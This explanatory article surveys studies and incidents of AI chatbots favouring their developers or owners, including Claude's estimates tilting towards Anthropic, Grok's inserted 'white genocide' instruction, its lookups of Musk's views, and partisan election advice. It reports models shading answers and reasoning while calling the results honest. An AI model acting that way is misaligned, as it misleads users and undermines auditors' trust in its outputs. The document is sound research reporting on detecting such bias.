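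The results can also depend on wording. With 1,000 answers per condition, even tiny effects are statistically significant, and GPT-5.5 appeared to disfavour OpenAI under the plain wording and to favour it under the casual one. An auditor who tried only one wording could have reported either bias, depending on which they chose.

Even if a model is also trying to please the user, that can't explain the gap, because whichever company the prompt names, the user plainly hopes the bubble won't pop.

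In another experiment, coding agents picked the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all four, but they were labelled at random in the file as the work of different models. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code picked answers labelled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and those labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. To test whether the agent just thought Opus 3 was the better model, Betley and colleagues asked the agents to rate the models' abilities. The ratings didn't match the pattern of choices. OpenAI's Codex favoured its own company's label on ordinary questions but not on proofs, so the evidence of favouritism is weaker for Codex.

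Models may also share a taste that looks like self-preference. Earlier work had found that language models prefer text written by language models when people do not. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) splits each result into three parts:

how often a judge picks a text = appeal of the writer to all judges + leniency of the judge + any extra when writer and judge are the same model

The extra was only 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 17 of 120 random relabellings of the models produced one at least as large. All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The author runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this as a possible conflict of interest. An auditor applying the same approach to the bubble question would check whether other developers' models also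 give lower numbers for Anthropic.

An auditor's own account can bias the answers a chatbot gives. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 users asked ChatGPT the same questions in the week before the 2026 US midterm elections, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The repeated answers without memory showed how much variation to expect from chance. Turning memory on moved answers about 0.1 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The effect is small and the results are preliminary, but an auditor should still test from a fresh account.

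### What the models disclosed

When the bubble question named Anthropic, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but seldom said it had affected their estimate. Disclosure was rarer when the bias lay in the choice of evidence. In another test, a user with an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer asked for research papers on how much interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper arguing that people can reshape dull jobs, compared with 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in more than half of its answers about an Anthropic offer. The other models did so less than 1% of the time.

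Written reasoning can also mislead. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and said the user would donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. In one run, the donation required an answer below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly calling its estimates honest. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 model often wrote openly that it was aiming for the good cause. An auditor who searched the reasoning for such admissions would have missed the bias in Claude's run.

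The share of biased answers can still be estimated from the totals:

share biased = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

where f is the fraction of answers on the favoured side when the model has a reason to favour it, and f₀ is the fraction when it has none. If f₀ is 50% and f is 60%, about 20% of the answers were biased. But nothing in the formula identifies which ones, so a user with a single answer can't tell whether it was among them.

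### Grok in May 2025

Users can notice a crude bias without testing for it. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and HBO Max. Musk often makes similar claims.

The computer scientist Jen Golbeck gave Grok a photo from a dog show that day, asked "is this true?" and got a reply about the same subject. Newsday (2025) reported that Golbeck concluded someone had hard-coded the response, because chatbot answers usually vary and these kept making nearly identical points. When a user asked Grok why it raised the topic, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to, according to SpaceDaily. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but xAI's account turned out to be similar.

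Late on Thursday, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* pointed out that xAI did not name the person responsible. The company also gave no motive, so the public did not learn whom the instruction was meant to serve.

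Golbeck thought a mistake in the change made the response appear far more often than intended. If it had appeared only in conversations about South Africa, users might have taken much longer to notice. Grok had a different instruction in February 2025, with a clearer beneficiary, to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had not asked for approval.

### Grok in July 2025

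Two months later, users noticed that Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions. xAI had released the model late on Wednesday 9 July, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025). MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reported that by that Friday the data scientist Jeremy Howard had shown that 54 of the 64 sources Grok cited on a question about Israel and Palestine concerned Musk's views, and TechCrunch had found the same behaviour on other topics.

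Grok displayed its searches, so users could see when it looked up Musk's views. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". After Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran broader searches and produced a long comparison of both sides. This suggested that the search for Musk's views depended on Grok being asked for its own opinion.

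Willison also had Grok recite its instructions, which didn't mention Musk and called for sources representing all sides. He guessed that the behaviour was unintended and that Grok had inferred whose views to consult from Musk's ownership of xAI. On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis". Two days earlier, the company had written in Grok's instructions that a fix to the underlying model was coming, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025).

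In both episodes, users saw a chatbot repeat its owner's opinions. An inserted instruction caused the first, and xAI attributed the second to the model's own reasoning about who had made it. Users established the behaviour within days but needed the company to confirm the cause.

### Election advice in 2026

In October 2026 the research studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 US races, asking about each race three times. When the models chose a major-party candidate, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 1,082 times out of 1,111 (97%), and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 952 times out of 1,038 (92%). Each model refused to answer more than a fifth of the 1,437 times it was asked. These counts are from *AI也有政黨傾向？*, by the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026).

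The models answered the same questions, so they can't both be neutral. It's much harder to say whether either tilt serves anyone. Musk had advised Trump, a Republican president, but OpenAI gains nothing obvious from recommending Democrats. Convovo then switched off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties, and Grok refused all three times in 441 of the races. Because both changes were made at once, the result doesn't show whether Grok's choices depended on its search results or on how the question was put. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the researchers also found extra instructions in some of Grok's requests that the user couldn't see. An auditor who has read a chatbot's published instructions may therefore not have seen all the instructions it receives.

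OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested the developer interface, and that ChatGPT refuses to tell people how to vote. According to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, Parikh replied that simple prompts got round the consumer apps' refusals and that the apps' recommendations largely matched those from the developer interface. The objection still has some force. In the giraffe test and similar ones, adding the instructions that Anthropic uses in its own chat app cut the bias of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 by more than half, so an auditor should test the product that people use.

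### From a tilt to its cause

The pro-Anthropic answers may stem from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes Claude as central to the company's commercial success. Betley and colleagues suggest that training on such passages could have produced a general preference for Anthropic. They think the bias is probably unintended, because the constitution also says that Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when helping people. Their data can't confirm that it was unintended, since a deliberately planted preference could produce the same 3.2-point gap.

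Changing the model's assigned identity, a second swap, might help to separate the two. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers told a model that it was a different model, its favourable associations moved to that model's company, even if the company was fictitious. If a bias moves with the assigned identity, it looks like a general habit of favouring whoever the model thinks made it. It would be more suspicious if the bias stayed with the original company, though ordinary training data could also cause that. Nobody appears to have tried this swap on the bubble question.

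A test that finds no favouritism is also hard to interpret. GPT models showed no tilt towards OpenAI in the bubble test, either because they don't favour the company or because that question didn't reveal a preference they have. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested whether models play down controversies about their own developers more than those about other companies. GPT-5.5 did so slightly, with an estimate of 0.031 and a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.053. Grok 4.20 had the highest estimate, 0.183.

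Both teams knew which companies to name in their prompts, just as auditors do when they test for bias towards a known vendor. Auditors lose that advantage when the beneficiary is a supplier, an investor or a government that none of them has thought to include.
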